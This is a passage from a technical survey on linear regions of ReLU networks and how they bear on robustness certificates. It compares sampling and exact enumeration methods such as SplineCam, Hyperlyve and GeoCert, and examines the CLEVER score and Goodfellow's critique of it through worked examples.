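Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, use the same name for a different quantity. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias and define the density of boundaries at x as the expected boundary area per unit of volume close to x. Averaging this density over the data gives their local complexity. For a ReLU with pre-activation z, the contribution at x is approximately

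‖∇z(x)‖₂ · ρ(z(x)),

where ρ is the density of the noise, averaged over the noise in earlier layers. The sum includes only ReLUs that can affect the output at x. On network A at (0, 0) with σ = 1, all three gradients have length 1 and the pre-activations are 4, −1 and −2. The contributions are about 0.0001, 0.242 and 0.054, so the density is about 0.30, most of it from the line x₁ = 1. This measure takes every ReLU into account, including those whose boundaries a few random directions would miss, but it is still an average and not a distance.

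### The claimed link with robustness

Humayun and colleagues kept training networks long after they classified the training data almost perfectly. Late in training, the local complexity around the data fell and accuracy under attack rose, an improvement they call delayed robustness. The region boundaries also moved away from the data and towards the decision boundary, which they call region migration. Both appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a small language model, although the language model used a smooth relative of the ReLU and so has no exact linear regions. When they added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's pre-activations during training, the delayed robustness disappeared or came much later.

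The evidence comes from attacks, so it gives no lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example. Looking for a theoretical explanation, Patel and Montúfar prove a bound on a network's total variation, which is the average length of its gradient over the data. Up to constants and error terms, the total variation is at most the local complexity times the largest Lipschitz constant of the layers that follow any hidden layer. A network with few boundaries near the data should therefore also be fairly flat there. But the total variation can still rise if the Lipschitz constants grow while the local complexity falls, and they note that the bound may not fully explain what happens in training.

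Their argument that low total variation rules out adversarial examples covers networks with a single input. With one input, the output must fall to zero along the interval between the data point and the tie, so a small average slope there rules out a tie. With more inputs, the output can fall to zero in a narrow, steep channel that takes up almost none of the volume and barely changes the average slope. They also observe that small gradients make adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find, but this doesn't show that there are none.

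*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) linked region migration to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. The study estimated local complexity with 12 directions and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Across image classifiers and language models, massive activations appeared as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose.

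They also set the four largest activations in a small language model to zero, which raised local complexity from 11.7 to 43.1 and cut the share of predictions that survived the attack from 59.4% to 2.0%. Setting four random activations to zero changed both figures only slightly. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the intervention also cut ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. General damage to the network may have caused both the fragility and the extra boundaries.

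Fahradyan and colleagues prove that if an activation is large enough, no ReLU boundary crosses a ball around the input, which would give a lower bound on d_B. They assume that this activation dominates every layer and that every ReLU has a large enough weight on it. The proof covers fully connected networks with skip connections, but not the attention and normalisation layers of the language models in the experiments.

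In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions near MNIST data for networks trained with and without labels. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy, while a network trained without labels by the SimCLR method had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. They suggest that many small regions could make a network less stable, but they tested accuracy and the quality of the learned features, not robustness.

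### How many samples a region needs

Whether random inputs find a region depends on its share of the volume. If a region fills a fraction v of the domain, one uniform sample misses it with probability 1 − v, and n independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − v)ⁿ.

For small v this is close to e^(−nv), so a 95% chance of finding the region takes about 3/v samples.

If both inputs to network A range from −6 to 6, the smallest region, at the top left, fills 8 of the 144 units of area, or 1/18. Ten samples miss it 56% of the time, and 53 are enough for a 95% chance of finding it.

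A region's share of the domain's volume, v, shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows because the widths multiply. A region one tenth as wide as the domain in each of 8 dimensions has v = 10⁻⁸, so finding it with 95% probability takes about 3 × 10⁸ uniform samples. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, even a region half as wide as the domain in every direction fills about 10⁻²³⁶ of it, so no feasible number of uniform samples would find that particular region.

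### Sampling against exact enumeration

Measuring how many regions sampling misses requires knowing the true number. Balestriero and LeCun compute it for a single layer by adding its ReLUs one at a time.

1. Start with the whole domain as one piece, and take the first ReLU.
2. Solve a linear programme to check whether the ReLU's hyperplane cuts the piece.
3. If it does, split the piece in two and continue with each part separately. If it doesn't, keep the piece whole.
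4. Repeat with the next ReLU. A piece that has gone through this check for every ReLU is a region.

On network A, the line x₁ = −4 cuts the plane into two pieces. The line x₁ = 1 cuts only the right-hand piece, which makes three, and x₂ = 2 cuts all three, which makes six. This takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 linear programmes, compared with eight for testing every on/off pattern. The saving is small here, but with K ReLUs the method needs at most K programmes per final region, while there are 2ᴷ patterns to test.

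For a deeper network, the same procedure splits each first-layer region along the second layer's boundaries, and so on. It can handle different regions in parallel. Balestriero and LeCun state that the running time grows linearly with the number of regions and with the number of inputs. However, the number of regions can itself grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

They compared this enumeration with uniform sampling on single layers with random weights and biases. For each layer, they ran sampling for as long as the enumeration had taken and averaged the number of regions it found over five runs.

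| Inputs | ReLUs | Regions | Found by sampling | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 127 | 100% |
| 2 | 256 | 631 | 611 | 96% |
| 4 | 64 | 1,107 | 866 | 78% |
| 4 | 128 | 4,271 | 3,288 | 77% |
| 4 | 256 | 95,954 | 70,635 | 73% |
| 8 | 64 | 8,396 | 2,875 | 34% |
| 8 | 128 | 386,566 | 136,748 | 35% |

The share of regions that sampling found fell sharply as the number of inputs rose, while the number of ReLUs made little difference. With eight inputs, sampling missed about two regions in three. The five runs still differed very little, so agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that a count is nearly complete.

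Balestriero and LeCun probably restricted the search to a bounded domain, but they don't state one. Uniform sampling needs a bounded domain, and the enumeration found only 631 regions, whereas 256 lines in random positions would cut the whole plane into 32,897. The size of the domain affects every figure in the table, since a smaller box cuts off parts of some regions and leaves others out.

### When missing the small regions matters

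Balestriero and LeCun themselves give the main defence of sampling, that it finds large regions very efficiently. With 299 samples, there is a 95% chance of finding a region that fills 1% of the domain, whether the network has two inputs or a thousand. The 34% in the table is a share of the number of regions, not of volume, so the 2,875 regions that sampling found may well cover most of the domain.

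New samples can also be used to check how much of the domain's volume a fixed list of known regions covers. If 300 new samples all fall in listed regions, then with 95% confidence the missing regions fill at most about 1% of the domain. This is enough to estimate an average, such as the share of the domain that receives a certain class. It doesn't bound how many regions are missing or how close they come to a given input, so it can't support a certificate. Balestriero and LeCun warn that sampling gives biased estimates of quantities such as the volume of the smallest region.

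Their comparison covers only untrained, shallow networks with at most eight inputs. Training changes the sizes of regions as well as their number. In one network trained on MNIST, Humayun and colleagues counted regions in two-dimensional windows of equal area. Two windows near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, and two farther away contained 32,018 and 33,273. If this is typical, uniform sampling of a trained network would miss the most regions near the decision boundary.

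Researchers can also sample near the data instead of uniformly over a box. The coverage formula still holds, with v replaced by the probability that one sample lands in the region. For questions about the area around an input, this is far more efficient than sampling the whole domain, but high dimension is still a problem. When points are drawn uniformly from an l₂ ball of radius r centred on the input in 784 dimensions, about one sample in 400 lands beyond a flat boundary at distance r/10 from the centre. For a boundary at distance r/2, the chance is below 10⁻⁵⁰, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the plane through the centre parallel to that boundary. Millions of samples could all share the input's activation pattern even though another region begins halfway to the edge of the ball.

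## Computing the partition exactly, and what it costs

Sampling can miss a region that reaches well into the ball around an input, so a proof needs a method that finds every region that matters. Several methods are described as exact, but they cover different parts of the input space. Some list every region in the whole space or in a large box. Some list the regions on a slice, usually a flat two-dimensional piece of the space. Others, such as GeoCert, explore only the regions near one input.

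Certifying robustness at radius r requires checking only the regions that intersect the ball of radius r around the input. For network A at (0, 0) with r = 1.4, these are the centre and right regions. The other four can't affect the result, so the proof doesn't require listing the whole partition.

Once the list of regions for a ball is complete, checking the margin is easy if the ball is a box, as in the l_∞ norm. The part of each region inside the box is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and an affine function on it is smallest at a corner. For network A and r = 1.4, the line x₁ = 1 cuts the square around (0, 0) into two rectangles. The margin at their corners is 2.7, 1.5 or 0.3, so every input in the square has the same class as (0, 0). With r = 1.6, the margin at the right-hand corners is −0.3, so those corners are adversarial examples.

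### SplineCam

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute the partition on a polygon that lies in a plane through the input space. Every point of the plane has the form p + sa + tb, where p is a fixed input, a and b are fixed directions, and s and t are its two coordinates. A ReLU with pre-activation v·x + c switches where

(v·a)s + (v·b)t + (v·p + c) = 0.

This is a line in the coordinates s and t, however many inputs the network has. SplineCam then works through the layers.

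1. Draw the line of every first-layer ReLU that crosses the polygon.
2. Compute the points where these lines cross each other or the polygon's edges. Sort the points along each line and join neighbours, which gives a graph.
3. Find the cells of the graph. Start from an edge on the polygon's boundary and search for the shortest other path between its two ends. The edge and the path enclose a cell. Continue from the edges on that path, using each interior edge twice, once for the cell on either side.
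4. In each cell, use the affine map of the first layer to write the second layer's hyperplanes as lines in the plane. This is called pulling them back. Cut the cell along them by repeating steps 2 and 3.
5. Do the same for every later layer. The decision boundary comes from pulling back the margin as if it were one more ReLU.

Network A has only two inputs, so its slice can be the square from −8 to 8 on both axes. The three ReLU lines divide the square into six cells. In the right cell, the margin is zero along the line x₁ = 1.5, which is the decision boundary there. In the centre cell, the line where the margin formula equals zero falls outside the cell, so the cell contains no decision boundary.

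The number of cells one layer makes on a slice grows at most quadratically with the number of lines and hardly depends on the number of inputs. On a single random layer of 1,000 ReLUs with 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. Adding inputs slightly reduced the running time because fewer lines crossed the square region of the slice.

Deep networks take longer per region. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions. For a five-layer convolutional network that distinguishes two breeds of cat, it found between 60,455 and 119,895 regions in 5 to 14 minutes. These times are for a machine with eight large graphics processors. In the VGG experiments, Humayun and colleagues also replaced the max-pooling layers with simpler ones, so SplineCam computed the exact partition of a modified network.

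A network's parameter count is a poor guide to its number of regions. On the same slice of MNIST, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814.

### What an exact slice leaves out

The line x₁ = 0 is a one-dimensional slice of network A's input space. It passes through the centre and top regions, and the margin on it is 2 up to x₂ = 2 and 4 − x₂ beyond that. The nearest tie on the line is (0, 4), at distance 4 from (0, 0). This calculation is exact, but the true radius is 1.5 because the nearest tie in the full input space is off the line.

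A tie found on a slice is also a tie in the full input space, so its distance from the input is an upper bound on the pointwise robustness, as with a successful attack. The bound can be very loose in high dimensions. In a random plane through an MNIST image, the distance to a flat boundary is typically about 20 times the true distance, because the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary has a projection onto the plane of length only about √(2/784) ≈ 0.05.

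Humayun and colleagues tested whether the orientation of the slice matters by taking 20 random slices around each of five photographs. Average region area varied 13 to 30 times less between slices than individual region areas varied within a slice. They suggest that one slice may therefore be enough to characterise the partition nearby. But averages over many regions always vary less than single regions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if they are right, the result applies to typical regions and not to the nearest boundary.

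A slice supports a certificate when all the allowed changes lie in it. For example, changing the brightness and contrast of an image u gives images of the form (1 + s)u + t·1, where 1 is the all-white image. If no pixel reaches its limit, these images lie in a plane, and the partition on that plane determines whether any of them changes class. Balestriero and colleagues leave an efficient extension to slices of more than two dimensions to future work.

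### How many regions there can be

In n dimensions, m hyperplanes create at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

cells, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece splits one existing cell in two. The new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, so the same formula limits the number of pieces. For the three lines of network A the bound is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The network has six regions because two of its lines are parallel.

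The maximum number of cells grows rapidly with the number of inputs. Fifty hyperplanes create at most 1,276 cells with two inputs, about 2.4 million with five and about 13.4 billion with ten. With fifty or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ on/off patterns are possible. Each deeper layer can divide every one of these cells further.

Real networks usually have far fewer regions than the maximum. In *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, Berzins (2023) summarises earlier work as showing that the number of regions typically grows polynomially with the number of ReLUs but exponentially with the number of inputs. Berzins also cites an MNIST network with only 22 ReLUs whose regions took tens of hours to count exactly on a server. The quoted figure of about 10⁷ regions must be rounded up, since 22 ReLUs have only 4.2 million possible activation patterns.

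### Listing every region in parallel

*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among many processors. The implementation is for networks whose first layer has no more ReLUs than inputs. In these networks, nearly all first-layer activation patterns correspond to actual regions, so testing each one wastes little time.

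For each pattern, a processor solves a linear programme to look for a witness point, an input that satisfies all the pattern's inequalities. If there is one, the same processor adds the second-layer ReLUs one at a time, much as in Balestriero and LeCun's enumeration. The witness point shows that the region extends to one side of each new hyperplane, so only the other side needs a linear programme.

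The experiments used 99 processors to test networks with two hidden layers of 11 to 15 ReLUs on images of handwritten characters. The running time grew in proportion to the number of regions, which exceeded 100 million in the largest cases. Adding two ReLUs to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten. Parallel processing made the computation about a hundred times faster for the smallest networks.

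On one network with 30 ReLUs, processing each of the 2¹⁵ first-layer patterns took 43 seconds on average, or about 390 hours in total. With 99 processors, that comes to four hours. The times varied widely because first-layer regions with more ReLUs on contained more second-layer regions. A ReLU that is off outputs a constant, so the second layer's input can vary in fewer directions.

If the tenfold growth continued, two layers of 20 ReLUs would take roughly seven weeks on the same processors. GeoCert found exact radii for a network of that shape in seconds. The two networks differed in training and task, but the gap shows how much computation can be avoided by considering only the regions near the input being certified.

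### Cutting edges instead of regions

Enumerating the partition one region at a time repeats work. In n dimensions, an edge inside the partition generally belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions, so a method that treats each region separately may compute the same intersection of that edge with a new boundary 2ⁿ⁻¹ times, or 128 times with eight inputs.

Berzins avoids this by storing only the corners and edges of the partition inside a bounded box. The method processes the ReLUs in order, layer by layer, and does the following for each.

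1. Run the network on all the corners found so far and record the sign of this ReLU's pre-activation.
2. Find the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
3. Place a new corner on each of these edges by linear interpolation and split the edge there. This is exact because the pre-activation is affine along the edge.
4. Join new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

In network A on the square from −8 to 8, the pre-activation x₁ + 4 rises from −4 at the left end of the bottom edge to 12 at the right end. It reaches zero a quarter of the way along, at x₁ = −4, which gives a new corner. The top edge gives a second corner at the same x₁, and the line between the two corners is the new boundary. Processing all three ReLUs this way gives 12 corners and six regions without solving any linear programmes.

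The signs also identify the regions. A corner or edge has a zero for every boundary it lies on, and replacing those zeros with plus or minus gives the patterns of the regions that meet there. All these steps suit a graphics processor, and Berzins reports processing millions of cells in seconds on a consumer machine.

The method is impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks, because the number of cells grows too fast. It could not start on MNIST images, since the box of valid images alone has 2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶ corners.

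### Hyperlyve and the largest partitions so far

In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) needed complete partitions to prove that control systems are stable. They trained a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the system's resting point, positive everywhere else and decreasing along every path the system can take. These conditions must hold throughout a domain, so every region in it needs checking.

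Hyperlyve starts from one first-layer region and crosses its facets to reach the others. For each new pattern, it solves a linear programme to find the largest ball that fits inside the region. If the ball has a positive radius, the geometric routine Quickhull computes the region's facets and corners. Each first-layer region then becomes a separate task for a processor, which finds the second-layer regions inside it, and so on. Regions inside different first-layer regions never overlap, so the processors don't need a shared list of visited regions.

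The table compares Hyperlyve with RPM and Relucent, two other programs that return the inequalities of every region, on five of the eight networks tested. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 77.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
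| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940.2 s |

Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as more than 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure matches the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu, where Hyperlyve was 44 times faster than RPM. On three of the eight networks, all with fewer than 1,000 regions, one of the other programs was faster. Region counts also depend on the domain, which probably explains why LunarLander has so few.

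Full enumeration was worthwhile for verifying a Lyapunov function on a four-dimensional model of a robot arm. Hyperlyve finished in 143 seconds, while two leading general-purpose verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both ran out of time after an hour. Within each region the network is affine, so only the robot arm's equations remain nonlinear. A robustness query has no such equations, so this advantage may not carry over to it.

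Hyperlyve could in principle certify robustness if its domain were the l_∞ ball around an input, but images have too many dimensions for this. In the worst case, the computation Quickhull needs grows as m to the power of half the number of inputs, where m is the number of hyperplanes, so 784 inputs give an exponent of 392. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programmes to work better than Quickhull as the number of inputs grows, but the number of regions would remain a problem.

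### When an exact method can miss a region

Many enumerators assume that the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning at most n of them meet at any point in n dimensions. This holds for almost all weights, but a network's design can violate it. A Lyapunov network must have a corner at the resting point, and Yarbrough and colleagues make all the first-layer hyperplanes pass through it. They report that RPM returned incorrect results on such networks. Hyperlyve avoids one source of error by simultaneously flipping all the ReLUs that share a hyperplane.

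Hyperlyve discards a new region if the largest ball inside it has a radius at or below a small tolerance. This test is meant to reject patterns that no open set of inputs produces, but it would also reject a real region that is thin enough. The published proof that Hyperlyve finds every region doesn't account for the tolerance. Missing such a region hardly matters for a plot or a count, but a certificate could be wrong if the region contains an adversarial example.

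### Counting the regions is already hard

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* shows that even the number of regions is hard to compute. For networks with one hidden layer, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether there is more than one region, but finding the exact number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Both results hold for all six definitions of a region that the paper compares.

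It is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers has more than one linear region. This result must apply to regions defined by the function the network computes, because any first-layer ReLU with a nonzero weight already gives two activation patterns. The network can still compute the same linear function under both patterns, as with ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), which equals t everywhere. In deeper networks, the hard problem is determining whether all the nonlinearities cancel in this way.

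Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions for these deeper networks even to within an exponential factor. Under three of the definitions, an algorithm can count the regions exactly using polynomial memory, although it may take exponential time.

These results allow the number of inputs to grow. If it stays fixed at n, the number of cells in one layer is bounded by a polynomial of degree n in the number of ReLUs, and listing all the cells takes polynomial time. This is consistent with Hyperlyve's success on 512 ReLUs with eight inputs and the difficulty Drammis and colleagues had with 30 ReLUs and hundreds of inputs. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), Gaines and Bi, who developed Relucent, also call exact computation of the partition intractable for most networks.

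### Competing claims to be first

Humayun and colleagues present SplineCam as the first provably exact method for computing a network's geometry over a specified region of the input space, which is too broad a claim if taken literally. Berzins lists earlier exact methods, including the mixed-integer count of 2018, and the SplineCam paper cites one based on linear programming, though it classes GeoCert as an approximation. The paper's narrower claim, that SplineCam was the first fast exact method for two-dimensional slices of many kinds of network, is more plausible.

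Drammis and colleagues believe they were the first to enumerate more than 100 million regions. They also describe their networks as larger than any in the earlier enumeration literature, which is true of the number of regions but not the number of ReLUs. Balestriero and LeCun had already enumerated the regions of a layer of 256 ReLUs, though with only four inputs. Hyperlyve's largest partition has fewer regions than that of Drammis and colleagues but comes from a network with 17 times as many ReLUs.

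## Which approximations leave a certificate valid

Listing every linear region of an image classifier takes far too long, so practical certification methods leave regions out or replace them with something simpler. Some of these approximations only make the certified radius smaller than it could be, but others can certify a ball that contains an adversarial example.

### The covering rule

Take an input u and the ball of radius r around it. Suppose a method has a list of sets of inputs and, for each set, a lower bound on the margin over every rival class. The ball contains no adversarial example if

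1. every point of the ball lies in at least one of the sets, and
2. the bound for each set is positive and holds at every point that the set shares with the ball.

This holds because any point v in the ball lies in some set on the list, so the margin at v is at least that set's bound. The bound is positive, so v has the same class as u.

The sets are usually linear regions, but the proof doesn't require this. They may overlap, extend outside the ball or contain no inputs. An unnecessary set can't make the certificate false, but it adds another bound that must be positive, which may reduce the radius the method can certify. A bound below the true minimum also keeps the certificate valid but may reduce the radius.

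All the valid methods so far fit this rule. The single-region certificate uses one set, the region containing u. A Lipschitz certificate also uses one set, the whole ball, with the bound g(u) − Lr, where L is the Lipschitz constant. Singla and Feizi include the formulas of patterns that no input produces, and FGP's hyperplane distances include regions outside the ball. Relaxations replace the network's true behaviour with a larger set.

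Leaving out a region breaks the first condition. On network A, the margin in the centre region is at least 1.5, so a method that overlooked the right region would certify a radius of 1.6 at (0, 0), where the true radius is 1.5. With r = 1.4, the same method would reach a true conclusion because the margin in the right region stays above zero, but its argument would be just as faulty. The method's output would not distinguish the two cases.

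A method can also list every region but still break the second condition if it estimates the smallest margin from samples. In the disc of radius 1.6 around (0, 0), the margin is negative only where x₁ > 1.5, which is 0.93% of the area. A hundred random points have a 39% chance of all missing that part, in which case the smallest sampled margin is positive.

### Network B

A small change to network A shows how much damage one missing region can do. Network B has the margin

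h(x) = g(x) − 3000 ReLU(−x₂ − 0.8) + 6000 ReLU(−x₂ − 0.801) − 3000 ReLU(−x₂ − 0.802).

The three new ReLUs are off above x₂ = −0.8. Below x₂ = −0.802 they are all on and their contributions cancel exactly, so h equals g in both regions. Between these lines, the ReLUs make the margin drop by 3 at x₂ = −0.801 and recover by x₂ = −0.802.

The margin at (0, 0) is 2, so a point moving straight down from there reaches a tie two thirds of the way to the bottom of the notch, at x₂ ≈ −0.8007. The true radius falls from 1.5 to 0.8007.

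Suppose a method draws 1,000 uniform samples from the disc of radius 1.5, records their activation patterns and searches those regions for ties. The strip is 0.002 wide and about 2.54 long inside the disc, so it covers 0.0051 of the disc's 7.07 units of area, or 0.072%. By the coverage formula for sampling, all the samples miss it with probability

(1 − 0.00072)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.49.

In those runs, the sampled regions have the same formulas as in network A, and the method certifies a radius of 1.5, almost twice the true radius.

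The valid methods all give certificates of at most 0.8007. The nearest ReLU line is x₂ = −0.8, so the single-region certificate is 0.8. GeoCert crosses that line, finds a tie between classes in the next region and returns 0.8007 after entering two of the network's 15 regions. The Lipschitz constant of network B is about 3,000, so the Lipschitz certificate is only 2/3000 ≈ 0.0007, which is valid but too small to be useful.

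About 4,200 samples would give a 95% chance of finding this particular strip, but the same argument holds for any fixed number of samples if the strip is made thinner and its sides steeper. The weights of 3,000 may look contrived, but they are needed because a missed region has to be thin when there are only two inputs. With many inputs, sampling can miss much larger regions. As the sampling estimates for 784 dimensions showed, it could miss an entire half-space of adversarial examples that begins halfway to the ball's edge.

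Sampling can still help list the regions if an exact check follows. For each listed region, the check takes every facet that meets the ball and tests whether the region on the other side is also listed. In network B the facet on x₂ = −0.8 would fail, because it leads to a region that no sample reached. If every facet passes and the list includes the region of u, the list covers the ball, since a straight line from u to any point of the ball can't leave the listed regions. But this check needs much the same facet computations as GeoCert, so sampling first probably saves little computation.

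### Whether GeoCert approximates the partition

In the introduction to their SplineCam paper, Humayun and colleagues write that GeoCert, the method of Jordan and colleagues, "approximates the DN partition to provide robustness certificates" (DN means deep network). They list it among earlier work that, in their account, relies entirely on approximating the partition. If GeoCert's regions were approximate in the way sampled ones are, its certificates would be open to the error in network B.

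GeoCert finds neighbouring regions by crossing facets rather than by sampling, and the regions it enters are exactly those of the network. Its partition is approximate only in the sense that GeoCert usually constructs just part of it, and the result can be partial in three ways.

GeoCert doesn't visit distant regions. When it orders its search by distance from u, every region it hasn't entered is at least as far from u as the radius it reports. The regions it has entered therefore cover the ball, so the first condition holds.

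If a user stops the search early, the smallest distance left in the queue is also a certified radius, for the same reason.

The Lipschitz version is less obviously valid, because it can skip regions that overlap the ball. For network A at (−3, 0), it returns the exact radius of 4.5 without entering the top right region, whose nearest corner is only 4.47 away. This is safe by the second condition of the covering rule. Every path into that region has a potential of at least 4.92, so GeoCert can bound the margin below by (4.92 − 4.5) × √10 ≈ 1.3 wherever the region overlaps the ball, without having the region's formula. The bound requires L to be a true upper bound on the margin's rate of change, and GeoCert uses proven bounds.

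Like GeoCert, SplineCam computes only part of the partition. GeoCert's part covers the ball around an input, but SplineCam's slice usually misses most of that ball. On network B, the one-dimensional slice x₂ = 0 does not intersect the strip, and the nearest tie on the slice is at 1.5.

### CLEVER, a score from sampled gradients

A Lipschitz certificate needs an upper bound on the margin's steepness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating the maximum steepness from samples instead in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which made the computation feasible for large image classifiers. They call the result the CLEVER score.

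They start from a valid theorem, the Lipschitz certificate limited to a ball of radius R around u. If L is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient in that ball, the smaller of g(u)/L and R is a certified radius. The theorem also covers ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps at region boundaries. The score replaces L with an estimate.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient's norm at each and keep the largest.
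2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a family of distributions with a finite upper end, and the fitted upper end serves as the estimate of L.
4. Report the smaller of g(u)/L and R.

The third step is meant to correct for samples that may miss the steepest point. Extreme value theory shows that the maximum of many random draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end.

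ReLU networks fit this theory poorly. Weng and colleagues show that for one hidden layer, the gradient's norm takes only finitely many values, and the probability of each is the fraction of the ball's volume covered by the regions where it occurs. Large batches therefore almost always contain the largest value, so their maxima converge to a single number, a case that the extreme value theorem excludes. With very many regions, the values may be close enough together for a smooth distribution to fit well. On every network they tried, a statistical test did not reject the fit for at least 93% of the images. But the test uses only the sampled gradients, so it can't detect a steep region that no sample reached.

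For Network B with R = 0.9 and 1,000 samples in total, there is a 52% chance that every sample misses the strip. Every sampled gradient then has length 0.5, and the score is 0.9, above the true radius of 0.8007. If any sample lands in the strip, the estimate of L is at least 3,000 and the score is at most 0.0007. The full procedure uses 512,000 samples and would almost certainly find this strip, but it would miss a strip a thousand times thinner about 72% of the time.

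### Where the scores were too high

If an attack succeeds at a distance below the score, the score is not a lower bound for that image. Weng and colleagues compared the score with the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack in the l_2 norm. On two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet-50, the score exceeded the attack's distance for at most 4% of images. On a third, Inception-v3, it did so for 15% to 25%, depending on the attack's target class. They call the estimates accurate for most examples and note that the score usually exceeded the attack's distance by only a small amount when it did so.

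Their averages for a seven-layer MNIST network show a larger problem. They tested the network with ordinary ReLUs and with bounded ReLUs, which stop increasing above a cap. Other researchers had proposed bounded ReLUs as a defence.

| Class aimed for | Score, ordinary | Attack distance, ordinary | Score, bounded | Attack distance, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 1.257 | 2.377 | 3.312 | 2.349 |
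| Random | 1.227 | 2.005 | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| Second most likely | 0.987 | 1.504 | 1.583 | 1.404 |

With bounded ReLUs, the score rose by between 60% and 163%, while the attack succeeded with slightly smaller changes. All three average scores are above the average distance at which the attack succeeded, so they can't be lower bounds for every image. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the defence worked on MNIST. More likely, the scores rose because a bounded ReLU has zero gradient above its cap, so many samples fell where the function is flat.

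The CLEVER score improved on an older estimator, which uses the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with the second most likely class as the target, the older estimate averaged 2.195, over eleven times the attack's distance of 0.188. The CLEVER score was 0.123.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit, which hardly affects the classification. Because the function is flat almost everywhere, sampled gradients are zero and the network appears perfectly robust.

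A staircase has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and CLEVER's theorem doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow repairs the example by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance that any sample lands on one arbitrarily small. Network B works the same way, with a strip in place of the ramps.

He adds that CLEVER fails silently, so a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed. Rounding can cause such a failure by turning a very small gradient into exactly zero. Singla and Feizi later cited his argument when they wrote that CLEVER is not a robustness certificate in general.

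*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied a few months later with three points about hidden gradients. First, CLEVER uses the class scores before they are converted to probabilities, so saturation in that conversion doesn't affect it. Second, it samples many points around the input, so it is likely to get beyond a small flat area. Third, its users are network designers who know what the network contains, so they can handle a staircase layer directly by applying the rounding when they run the network and treating it as the identity when they compute gradients. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation.

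Weng and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. Reducing the images' colour depth from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score from 0.142 to 0.102 when the target was the second most likely class, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115. Neither layer inflated the score, so the technique prevents the failure when the designer knows which layer hides the gradients.

They claim too much when they conclude that their results remedy the concerns. The modified gradient belongs to the network without the rounding layer, so the score no longer estimates the Lipschitz constant of the network in use. Network B also has no layer to bypass. Its gradients are correct at every sample, and the error comes from where the samples fall. In the same paper, they still describe CLEVER as "a score of estimated lower bound", which is accurate and concedes Goodfellow's main point.

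The paper also introduces a second-order score, which uses the gradient at u and an estimate of how fast the gradient changes nearby. This score is only for smooth networks. A ReLU network's gradient is constant inside each linear region, so the estimated rate of change would be zero and the formula would reduce to g(u) divided by the gradient's length at u. For network A at (0, 0) this is 2/0.5 = 4, the result of extending the centre formula beyond its region.

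### What random samples can establish

Samples do support a different kind of guarantee, about random changes instead of worst-case ones. Suppose that a random change from a stated distribution alters the predicted class with unknown probability p. If n independent changes all leave the class as it was, then with confidence 1 − α,

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n), which is about ln(1/α)/n.

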